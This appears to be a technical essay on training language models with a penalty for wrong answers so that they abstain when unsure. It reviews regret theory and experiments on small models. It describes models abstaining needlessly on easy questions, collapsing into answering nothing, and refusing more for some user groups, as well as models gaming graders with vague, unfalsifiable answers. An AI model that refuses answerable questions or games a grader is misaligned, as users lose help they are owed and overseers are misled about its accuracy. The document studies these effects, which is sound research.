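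The traditional ratio in criminal law comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting counts as answering and acquitting as abstaining, this gives a λ of 10 and a threshold of about 91%. Garrett and Mitchell report that most judges, lawyers and legal scholars share the principle behind the ratio, but most of the public does not. In surveys of more than 12,000 Americans, 61% considered convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty equally harmful, which implies a λ of 1. Convicting the innocent was worse according to 25%, and acquitting the guilty was worse according to 14%.

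These attitudes appear to affect verdicts. In a mock trial that Garrett and Mitchell describe, 58% of the people most worried about acquitting the guilty voted to convict, compared with 25% of those most worried about convicting the innocent, though both groups had seen the same evidence.

### What distorts the answers

The answers a survey offers can determine whether a majority considers one error worse. For decades, the General Social Survey, a large American poll, has asked whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to let a guilty person go free, without offering "equally bad" as an answer. 74% chose convicting the innocent, almost three times the share that Garrett and Mitchell found when they let respondents rate the errors as equally bad.

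Percentages and counts can also give different impressions of the same trade-off. The median patient in Boone and colleagues' study would let the false alarm rate rise by 85 percentage points to find more cancers and by 55 points to find more polyps. The first increase is only about one and a half times the second, but because cancer is much rarer than polyps, the ratios of 4,250 and 22 differ by a factor of almost 200. The survey displayed both percentages and counts, but if participants mainly looked at the percentages, the ratios reflect how rare cancer is more than how much worse people think it is.

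"Miss rate" is ambiguous in a similar way. Weinstock and colleagues trace a widely quoted miss rate of 2% to a study in which emergency departments sent home 19 people who were having heart attacks. Those 19 were about 2% of the people with heart attacks, but less than 0.2% of the 10,689 patients in the study. An expert who reads 2% as the chance that a reassurance is wrong would arrive at a λ of 49, while 19 in 10,689 gives about 560. An average risk can also give the wrong λ, because λ depends on the risk of the borderline patient. If the patients sent home have risks spread evenly between 0% and 2%, their average risk is 1%, but the borderline patient's is 2%.

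Fear of being sued may push the penalty up. Missed heart attacks lead to more American malpractice claims than any other condition, according to Weinstock and colleagues, while a patient who catches pneumonia during an unnecessary hospital stay may never think of suing. Samuels and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of physicians believe doctors order more tests because they fear litigation. Neither survey asked respondents for their reasons, so we do not know how much of the median λ of 399 reflects risk to the doctor rather than harm to patients.

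Anticipated regret could have a similar effect. *How do physicians decide to treat* gave 41 physicians written cases about blood clots in the lung and leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat when the benefits were smaller relative to the harms, as the threshold method predicts. But a model that included regret matched their choices slightly better than one based only on average outcomes. Hindsight can add to this effect, because a disaster looks more predictable once it has happened. A pharmacist who has just reviewed a fatal bleed may overestimate how often such bleeds occur and ask for a higher penalty than she would have a month earlier.

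People also do not always act on the preferences they state. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* describes newer experiments by Garrett, Mitchell and colleagues. Participants' views on the two errors influenced whether, as eyewitnesses, they would identify a suspect, but had little to do with whether they would call the police about a stranger at a neighbour's door. Doctors may be unable to meet their own standards. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* reports that Dutch family doctors aim for a missed diagnosis rate of 0.1% to 1% for heart attacks and similar emergencies. In studies of normal surgery hours, 0.7% to 2% of patients with chest pain had such an emergency when the doctor had first suspected something less urgent. A Dutch study of 298 patients that included out-of-hours clinics found a missed diagnosis rate of 8.2%. A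 λ inferred from these doctors' decisions would probably be lower than one based on their stated targets, partly because they cannot measure a patient's risk precisely enough.

### What experts know and what they prefer

A threshold depends on both facts and values, and expertise applies mainly to the facts. The 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues gives the example of a drug that lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of patients. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowers the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. A cardiologist knows better than the patient how well the drug works. But if the patient considers a stroke twice as bad as a heart attack, the threshold rises back to 10%, and the cardiologist's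 expertise can't show that the patient is mistaken.

Asking experts only for a threshold or a penalty doesn't reveal why they disagree. Suppose that a doctor who gets no answer about warfarin phones a pharmacist, who always gives the right one, and let the cost of that call be one unit. One expert asks for a λ of 9 and another for a λ of 99. They might agree that a serious bleed is as bad as 1,000 phone calls, but disagree about whether false reassurance causes one in 1% of cases or 10%. The average cost of an error is then 10 or 100 units, and better data could settle the disagreement. Or they might agree on 1% but disagree about whether a bleed is as bad as 1,000 calls or 10,000. The penalties would again be 9 and 99, but data on patients would not bring the experts closer to agreement.

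A developer can therefore learn more by asking separate questions. Pharmacists are well placed to estimate how often doctors act on false reassurance, how often a bleed follows, and how long it takes to get an answer by phone. Their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how many delayed prescriptions are worth one avoided bleed. Surveying more experts will not settle whose values should count instead, because that is a question of authority.

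The values patients express can still depend on facts they lack. Only 7% of the women in Schwartz and colleagues' survey agreed that some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never affect a woman's health. After reading a short explanation of an early abnormality that often never becomes invasive, 60% wanted to take it into account when deciding about screening. In Boone and colleagues' study, 47 participants at first accepted every number of false alarms they were offered in exchange for finding one more cancer. When the researchers restated the possible harms, about a third set a limit, but 30 still accepted the maximum.

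## How does a model behave when the penalty is too low or too high?

Experts in the same field can disagree about λ by a factor of a hundred, so developers will often train models with the wrong penalty. The damage depends on whether the penalty is too low or too high, and on how many of the model's answers are close to the threshold.

### The cost in theory

Suppose a model knows the probability q that its answer is right and follows its reward exactly. A mis-set penalty then changes its behaviour only on questions where q lies between the threshold used in training and the true threshold. If the true λ is 9 but the developer trains with 4.5, the model answers when q is above 81.8% instead of 90%. It still correctly withholds answers with a 70% chance of being right and gives those with a 95% chance. But it also gives answers with an 85% chance, which lose an average of 0.5 points each under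 the true penalty. If the developer trains with 18, the threshold rises to 94.7%, and the model withholds answers with a 93% chance of being right, which would gain an average of 0.3 points each under the true penalty.

The value lost by using a given threshold instead of the best one is called regret. It depends on how common each value of q is. In the simplest case, all values from 0 to 1 are equally common. If the true threshold is t and the model answers above a threshold s, its average score per question is

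∫ₛ¹ [q(1 + λ) − λ] dq = (1 + λ)(1 − s)(1 + s − 2t)/2.

The expected value is highest when s = t. The regret is (1 + λ)(s − t)²/2, so the model loses ((s − t)/(1 − t))² of the attainable value. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions when the true λ is 9.

| Penalty used in training | Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Score | Share of attainable value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
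| 1 | 50% | 500 | 125 | −750 | 1,600% |
| 4.5 | 81.8% | 182 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 67% |
| 9 | 90% | 100 | 5 | 50 | 0% |
| 18 | 94.7% | 53 | 1.4 | 38.8 | 22% |
| 99 | 99% | 10 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 81% |

Halving the penalty causes three times as much regret as doubling it, because it moves the threshold further (8.2 percentage points instead of 4.7) and regret grows with the square of that distance. With any penalty below 4, the model scores less than zero and would do better to abstain on every question. If the model knows q, a penalty that is too high can at most reduce its expected score to zero, because every answer it still gives has positive expected value.

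Setting the penalty too high can be the worse mistake if q is distributed differently. Suppose a specialised model has a 93% chance of being right on 800 of the 1,000 questions and a 50% chance on the rest. If the true λ is 9, it should answer only those 800, which earns 240 points. Training with 4.5 leads to the same choices and loses nothing. Training with 18 makes the model abstain on every question and lose all 240 points.

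### Logic puzzles

Real models only approximate this ideal. To see how they respond to the penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with six different penalties. Each of the 80,000 training puzzles describes five to seven people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model must work out who lies. About a third of the puzzles are harder than the rest.

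With no penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves about 3% wrong. Errors fell below 1% at λ = 10, where the model abstained on about 40% of the puzzles. With penalties from 1 to 5, it abstained on roughly 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so it had learned to abstain selectively.

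Mohamadi and colleagues then scored each model under every penalty. The model trained with no penalty scored 0.837 per puzzle when errors cost nothing and −2.36 when they cost 20. The model trained at λ = 5 went only from 0.659 to 0.547. It gave up 0.18 points per puzzle if errors turned out to be free, while the unpenalized model lost almost 3 points if they turned out to cost 20. (One figure caption in the paper gives error rates of 10% to 15% for the highest penalties, but these scores are possible only with the much lower rates in its main text.)

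The model trained at λ = 20 abstained on every puzzle and scored 0. The model trained at λ = 10 scored 0.559 when evaluated with a penalty of 20 per error, so abstaining on everything was not the best response to that penalty. The training process caused the total abstention, and it can go wrong even when the penalty is correct.

At λ = 10, the model went through a similar phase but recovered. Around step 80 of 312, it abstained on about 90% of the puzzles, including nearly all the easier ones. By step 300, it abstained on only about 10% of the easier puzzles, though still on more than 95% of the harder ones. A developer who checked the model at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was far too high.

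Even the recovered model abstained on some puzzles it could easily have solved. The model trained without a penalty solved one puzzle on every attempt, while the model trained at λ = 10 abstained on 72% of its attempts at that puzzle. In one transcript, it followed the same reasoning as the unpenalized model but abstained one step before the solution.

### Mathematics problems

The penalty had a smaller effect when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They tested it on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

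| Training penalty λ | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed about six errors for every correct answer lost, which is worthwhile if an error is more than about 0.17 times as bad as losing a correct answer. Raising λ from 5 to 10 removed 2.5 errors per hundred problems but lost 19 correct answers, so it is worthwhile only if the true λ is above about 7.6. These error rates are a little too high because the grader marked some correct answers in unusual notation as wrong. At λ = 5, such answers made up about a fifth of the supposed errors.

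The next table gives each model's average score per problem under each true penalty. The scores come from a separate test with one attempt per problem.

| Training penalty | True λ = 0 | True λ = 1 | True λ = 2 | True λ = 5 | True λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| 1 | 0.883 | 0.818 | 0.753 | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | 0.571 | 0.273 |
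| 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | 0.392 |

If the true λ is 10, a model trained with a penalty of 5 scores 28% below the best result for that λ, and one trained with a penalty of 1 scores 41% below it. If the true λ is 1, a model trained with a penalty of 10 scores 25% below the best result. The models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 score about the same unless the true λ is 10, and most of the differences between them are too small to rank them reliably. Only the model trained with no penalty scores worse than one that always abstains. Halving the penalty did much less harm here than in the theoretical example, probably because this model gets most problems right and has fewer answers near the threshold.

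Whether an abstention is needless also depends on the true penalty. The model trained at λ = 10 abstained on 878 problems in at least half of its attempts. The unpenalized model got 75% of its attempts at these problems right and 25% wrong. Answering them would gain about 51 points per hundred attempts if the true penalty were 1, but lose about 171 if it were 10.

### Medical questions

The medical results show less room for error in setting the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on 25,600 questions from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical entrance exam questions, and tested it on another 4,183. We can use the published rates to calculate how each model would score under other penalties, in points per hundred questions.

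| Training penalty | Answered | Right when answering | True λ = 1 | True λ = 2 | True λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.1% | 0.2 | −49.8 | −199.5 |
| 1 | 53.8% | 59.3% | 10.0 | −11.9 | −77.5 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 75.5% | 10.7 | 5.6 | −10.0 |
| 5 | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

A penalty one step too low makes this model score worse than if it never answered. If errors cost 2, the model trained with a penalty of 1 loses about 12 points per hundred questions, and if they cost 5, the model trained with a penalty of 2 loses 10. A penalty one step too high does little harm. If errors cost 2, for example, training with a penalty of 5 reduces the score from 5.6 to 4.4. This is close to the pattern in the theoretical example, probably because the model is unsure about many of its answers.

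Abstaining on 99.6% of the medical questions at λ = 10 was reasonable, because none of the medical models reached the 90.9% accuracy that this penalty requires. With a penalty of 10 per error, even the cautious model trained at λ = 5 would lose about 3 points per hundred questions. At the same penalty, models still answered about 60% of the logic puzzles and 66% of the mathematics problems, so we cannot tell whether a penalty is too high without knowing how good the model is. A larger model would probably answer many more of the medical questions.

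The caution mostly carried over to MedQA, a set of much longer questions that describe a patient's case. The model trained at λ = 5 answered 5.6% of them and got 85.7% of those right. But the model trained at λ = 1 answered 75.6% of the MedQA questions, compared with 53.8% of the MedMCQA questions, even though it was slightly less accurate on MedQA.

### The same penalty can produce very different models

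In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on MedMCQA. They kept the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward r for abstaining. Answering has the higher expected reward when q − (1 − q) > r, so the threshold for q is (1 + r)/2 and the equivalent λ is (1 + r)/(1 − r).

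| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Granite: abstained | Granite: wrong | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0% | 50.8% | 0% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 78% | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 100% | 0% | 41% | 10.3% |

Granite never abstained at a threshold of 25% and always abstained at 65%. Qwen, which had more medical knowledge to begin with, abstained on only 41% of the questions at the highest threshold. The test had only about 100 questions, so these percentages could easily be off by several points, but the gap between 41% and 100% is too large to be due to chance.

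A model's earlier training also affects how often it abstains. In some runs, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite on example answers that included "I don't know" before applying the reward. At λ = 1, Granite abstained on 78% of the medical questions without this fine-tuning. With it, Granite abstained on 73% if the "I don't know" examples were random, but on only 7% if they were the questions it had originally got wrong. On mathematics problems, the last method instead increased abstention, to 96%. A developer therefore cannot expect a penalty that worked for one model to produce the same caution in another.

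A model's accuracy can also change during training, so a penalty that is slightly too high for the untrained model may suit the trained one. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics problems. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 2.34. With a penalty 25% higher, the model needed to be right 75% of the time. Its accuracy passed that level within 40 steps, and it still answered 94% of the problems. With four times the break-even penalty, it needed to be right 90% of the time but reached only 77% to 80%, and it stopped answering within 80 steps.

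### Charging for needless abstentions

Another way to limit excessive caution is to deduct points when a model abstains on a question that has an answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions of which about 30% were unanswerable, for example because they asked for the value of an undefined variable. On the unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and another 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and the penalty for abstaining was 0, 0.5 or 1.

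| Charge for needless abstention | Abstained on answerable questions | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2% | 46.1% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 20.4% | 57.2% | 68.1% |

Penalizing needless abstentions cut them by almost half, but it also made the model answer more unanswerable questions. Both effects follow from the reward. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem if it is solvable, and can always explain what is missing if it is not. Without the penalty, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance that the problem is unsolvable is above one in three. With a penalty of 1, that chance must be above 60%.

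This method works better when the question lacks information than when the model lacks knowledge. The question about warfarin and fluconazole has a correct answer, so the model would lose a point for saying "I don't know" but none for false reassurance, which again rewards guessing. A developer could keep λ as the penalty for wrong answers and add a smaller one for needless abstentions, but on answerable questions this would lower the confidence threshold for answering, much as a smaller λ would.

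### Vague answers and shorter reasoning

A model can avoid a high penalty without abstaining if it gives answers too vague to be wrong. "Warfarin interacts with many medicines, so monitor this patient closely" is true, but the doctor can't tell from it whether fluconazole is one of them. Suppose a grader would accept this answer 95% of the time and a specific answer 80% of the time. At λ = 9, the vague answer earns 0.5 points on average, the specific one loses 1, and abstaining earns 0. The vague answer's advantage over the specific one is 0.15 × (1 + λ), so it is ten times as large at λ = 9 as with no penalty.

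Graders sometimes accept such answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the automatic checker favoured vague diagnoses that fit many diseases, and that models also earned points by adding rare diseases to every case. The paper proposes comparing each diagnosis with several closely related but wrong ones, and deducting points if it matches most of them.

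The easiest way to avoid errors in a longer answer is to say less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that an answer with one correct fact and an answer with 50 correct facts both count as perfectly accurate, so a model rewarded for accuracy learns to write much shorter and less detailed answers. If the model is also rewarded for the number of facts, it can add irrelevant ones. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that answers became shorter during training. In medicine, shorter answers could contain fewer wrong statements but leave out needed advice, and such omissions accounted for most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark.

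Developers have tried at least two remedies. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, calls the problem "penalty-induced conservatism" and describes increasing the penalty only as the model gets better at its main task. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) instead rewards the model for covering a list of points that a full answer should contain. For the warfarin question, the list might include bleeding risk, extra clotting tests and a possible dose change.

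Higher penalties can also shorten a model's reasoning. In the logic puzzle experiment, responses averaged more than 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at first, and fell to between 1,200 and 2,200 with the higher penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues see this partly as a benefit, because it reduced computation by 25% to 30% at λ = 1 and 2. The drop was also partly due to their set-up, which deducted 1.5 times λ for any response longer than 4,096 tokens. But in 59% of the 44 abstentions they examined, the stated reason was time or effort, as in "This is taking too long." Some of these puzzles might have been solvable with more reasoning, so the penalty may have discouraged reasoning as well as guessing.

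### Some groups get fewer answers

Under a single penalty, a model can answer far fewer questions for one group than for another. Suppose its chance of being right is spread evenly between 70% and 100% for questions in English, and between 60% and 95% for questions in Greek. At λ = 1, it answers every question in both languages. At λ = 9, it answers 33% of the English questions and 14% of the Greek ones. At λ = 19, it answers 17% of the English questions and none of the Greek ones.

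*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if a model's confidence is statistically independent of group. This is unlikely in practice because, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes, models tend to be less certain about groups under-represented in their data.

The answers a model still gives can also be less reliable for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested classifiers on five image and text datasets. As the classifiers abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five, but the least accurate group gained less than the others or lost accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the least accurate group and from 77% to 95% for the next least accurate.

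In one of their examples, a classifier is trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so the classifier can learn to detect the tube instead. It may then miss the fluid, with high confidence, in patients who have no tube, and these patients are the most likely to need a diagnosis. Raising the threshold helps them little, because the classifier abstains only when its confidence is low.

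Evidence about language models is more mixed, and little of it comes from models trained with an error penalty. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems in three languages. When the prompt warned that some problems might be unsolvable, multilingual models abstained on solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English. Without the warning, two of the models abstained on them less often in Greek than in English.

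*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that an older version of Claude refused almost 11% of questions when users were described as less educated, non-native English speakers. GPT-4 refused 0.03% and Llama 3 refused 1.83%.

Unequal coverage can also distort research. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. It gave no usable label for 75% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters, 29.4% of Asian voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. A researcher using the remaining labels would estimate that White voters were 10.3 years older than Black voters on average, when the true gap was 4.3 years. Most of this error arose because the model left many older Black voters unlabelled. Some of the missing labels were explicit refusals, which probably reflect safety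 training more than uncertainty, so an error penalty would not necessarily produce the same pattern.

Coverage can differ between groups simply because some groups get harder questions. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how well students will answer mathematics questions. With overall abstention set at about 20%, the rates were 19–22% for every gender group but rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones, most likely because older students get harder questions.

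Equalizing error rates across groups does not equalize coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps every group's error rate below the same limit, and acknowledges that groups with more errors will still get fewer answers. Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group before abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups, but their training method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to.

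Lower coverage for Greek speakers could still be the right policy if the model is less reliable in Greek and everyone has the same alternatives to the model. But if Greek speakers also find it harder to reach a pharmacist who understands them, using one λ for both groups will withhold answers from the people who most need them.

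## Does training produce the caution that the penalty asks for?

If a developer sets λ to match the true costs, Chow's rule gives the best confidence threshold, but the model may not learn it. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward replies slightly more likely. The same weights produce the replies to every question, so an update based on one question also affects replies to the others. The model also learns only from replies it produces, so once it stops answering a question, it can't learn that answering would earn a higher reward. Training with the right penalty can therefore produce a model that answers nothing. A detail of GRPO can instead make the model less cautious than intended.

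### How silence spreads to easy questions

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ternary reward can make a model abstain even on questions it would almost certainly answer correctly.

Suppose λ is 4.5, so the threshold is 81.8%. The model has a 25% chance of being right on eight of ten training questions and a 95% chance on the other two. It should answer only the two easy ones, because answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.725. If the model could adjust its willingness to answer separately for each question, training would teach it to do this. But part of that willingness is common to all questions. Answering the eight hard questions loses 25 points in total, while answering the two easy ones gains only 1.45, so training lowers the shared part and makes the model less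 willing to answer any question.

The model can collapse into answering nothing only if it loses points on average by answering everything, meaning its average accuracy on the training questions is below the threshold. In simulations with an average accuracy of 55%, Che and colleagues found no collapse at λ = 1, where the threshold is 50%, but at λ = 4.5 the simulated model ended up answering nothing.

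In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov offer separate evidence that lessons spread in this way. They measured how much an update on one kind of question would change a model's verdict on another kind. In four small models, the effect was 89% to 103% as large as on questions of the same kind. They also trained a model to find bugs, giving it only programs that had bugs. The share of correct programs that it called correct fell from 80% to zero after 30 steps.

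### Why the model gets stuck

A model that rarely answers has few chances to learn that answering can earn more than abstaining. Suppose it answers an easy question one time in 1,000, and the algorithm samples eight replies per question. In 99.2% of cases, all eight are abstentions and earn 0, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. Some versions of GRPO discard such groups and sample new ones. Che and colleagues show that this doesn't help, because the algorithm then needs so many more samples that the average effect per sample stays the same.

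Developers usually rely on an anchor to stop a model from changing too much. The anchor is a charge for differing from the original model, and its size depends on a statistical measure called the KL divergence. Let P be the probability of answering and v its log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), with v₀ as the log-odds in the original model. If β is the weight of the anchor, training moves v in proportion to

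P(1 − P) × [q(1 + λ) − λ − β(v − v₀)].

The terms q(1 + λ) − λ are the expected reward for answering, and β(v − v₀) is the anchor's pull towards the original model. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in 1,000. Suppose the original model answered 88% of the time. When the model answers one time in 1,000, v is more than four times as far from v₀ as when it answers half the time, but the anchor's pull after this multiplication is only 1/56 as strong.

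The anchor can also deduct only a limited amount. For this original model, it deducts 2.12β for answering nothing, or about 0.02 points per question at a typical weight of β = 0.01. In the example, answering nothing improves the score by about 2 points per question. An anchor that measured the difference in the opposite direction would deduct more and more as the model answered fewer questions, but standard training does not use that version.

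A developer who watched only the average reward would probably think training was going well. In the example, the average rises from about −2.1 points per question to 0. The best possible policy would score only 0.145, so the model that never answers achieves about 93% of the possible improvement.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using short-answer trivia questions. For 80% of the training questions, the original model had a 15% to 35% chance of being right, and for the rest it had at least a 90% chance. The penalty was 4.5. The model had to begin each reply with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for abstaining, so the researchers could read off the exact probability that it would answer.

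They then looked at 500 new questions that the original model nearly always got right. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to reply, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so training had not removed its ability to answer correctly.

As a control, the researchers repeated each run with the anchor in place but without the effect of rewards on the hard questions. The median probability stayed at 1.000 at every check, so the hard questions had caused the silence on the easy ones. At the end of the original runs, they measured how strongly the reward and the anchor were still changing the model. The reward's effect was zero and the anchor's was less than a billionth, compared with a reward effect of 108 in the control.

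A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually recovered. It started out more cautious. When allowed to abstain, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer. By step 10 it had stopped answering, and it did not start again for about 6,000 steps. By step 7,943 the median probability of answering had returned to 1.0, although the average was only 0.65. This was a single run, and few developers would have waited that long. *TIAR* trained its models for 20 steps, and the logic puzzle training by Mohamadi and colleagues lasted 312, although a step can change a model more in one experiment than in another.

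All of these models belong to one family, and Che and colleagues chose the mixture of questions to meet their condition for collapse. They did not test models that write "I don't know" in their own words after thinking about a question, as a medical model probably would. They propose having the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only when the model is in use.

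### High thresholds are easier to fall below

High-stakes fields need high thresholds, so a model's average accuracy is more likely to fall below them. At λ = 9, the condition for collapse holds whenever average accuracy is below 90%. At the emergency clinicians' median λ of 399, it holds below 99.75%. Developers also have a reason to choose difficult training questions, which lower average accuracy, because a model learns nothing from a question it gets right on every attempt.

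Adding easy questions would raise average accuracy without changing the right threshold for any single question, but a developer might need a great many of them. If the invented example had eight easy questions and two hard ones, average accuracy would be 81%, still just below the threshold of 81.8%. At λ = 99, no mixture of these questions would reach the threshold, because the model is right only 95% of the time on the easy ones.

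Even a penalty of 1 can be too high for some training questions. AA-Omniscience, a difficult test of factual knowledge, adds a point for each correct answer and deducts a point for each wrong answer. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer that training at λ = 1 on similar questions would at first push at least 33 of these models towards abstaining. Their inference assumes that each model abstains whenever its confidence is below a sharp cutoff, which may not be true. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

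### How GRPO can lose the penalty

After subtracting the group's average from each reward, standard GRPO divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the reply's probability. A larger penalty increases both the difference and the spread, so the division can cancel the effect of the increase. The table shows this for groups of four replies.

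| Replies in the group | λ | Wrong answer, before and after division | "I don't know", before and after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | 1 | −0.5 → −1 | +0.5 → +1 |
| 2 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | 9 | −4.5 → −1 | +4.5 → +1 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | 1 | −1.25 → −1.51 | −0.25 → −0.30 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | 9 | −7.25 → −1.72 | +1.75 → +0.42 |

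In the group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages are the same at both penalties. λ makes no difference in any group with only two different rewards, but it still matters when all three kinds of reply are present. In the bottom half of the table, training makes abstention less likely at λ = 1 and more likely at λ = 9, as it should.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that groups with all three kinds of reply were rare and became rarer as training went on. The researchers wanted one model to follow whatever threshold the user put in the prompt. An earlier attempt with standard GRPO had failed, and when they repeated it, the model abstained about equally often at thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%. Their own method, RLEC, leaves out the division, and with it the model abstained more at higher thresholds.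 When they put the division back, the difference between thresholds almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the division hides the penalty, although they varied the threshold within one model and did not train a separate model for each penalty.

The drawback of leaving out the division is that, in a group of wrong answers and abstentions, a penalty of 9 changes the model nine times as much as a penalty of 1. When He and colleagues used penalties of up to 9 without the division throughout training, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply. Penalties of 99 or 399 would probably be even harder to use.

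The division can also make other rewards harder to adjust. *TIAR* first tried raising the reward for abstaining on hard questions. This also raised the group average, which reduced the advantage of correct answers, and accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. The final method makes the adjustment after the division, so it affects only abstentions.

### Rare answers make every penalty act like 1

When a group of eight replies contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage after the division is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. On average, training therefore encourages answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

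At λ = 9, the model should withhold an answer with a 70% chance of being right. But the average advantage of giving that answer is 0.7 × 2.65 − 0.3 × 2.65 = +1.06, so training makes the model more likely to give it. As answers become more common, more groups contain several of them, so the penalty starts to matter again and training makes answering less likely. In theory, according to Che and colleagues, the model settles at roughly one answer per group on such questions. The group size, which developers usually choose for technical reasons, therefore affects how often the model gives answers it should withhold.

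Che and colleagues checked this by training only a small component that decided whether to answer, while the rest of the 1.5B model stayed fixed. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect at every answer rate they tested.

The division does not stop a model from learning to always abstain, because training still discourages answers with less than a 50% chance of being right. It also did not cause the collapses described above, since the 1.5B and 7B runs used an algorithm without it. *Honesty Is a Race* adds that, with the division, the effective threshold also depends on how much accuracy varies from question to question. Two training sets with the same average accuracy could therefore produce different thresholds.

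### Accuracy changes during training

A model's average accuracy can cross the threshold as the model learns. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment with school mathematics, the original model's accuracy of 70.1% gave a break-even penalty of 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps with penalties above and below that value, then tested it on 500 new problems.

| Penalty relative to break-even | λ | Threshold t | Problems the model abstained on |
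|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 times | 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 4 times | 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At λ = 2.9, the model became accurate enough while it was still answering. It abstained on 6% of problems, mostly ones that the original model had often got wrong. At λ = 9.4, it stopped answering before it became accurate enough, and it abstained even on problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. These runs did not use the division, so the division cannot explain why the model stopped answering.

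Accuracy rose even at the lowest penalty, where the model skipped hardly any problems. In one run it went from 71% to 79%. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come only from skipping difficult problems.

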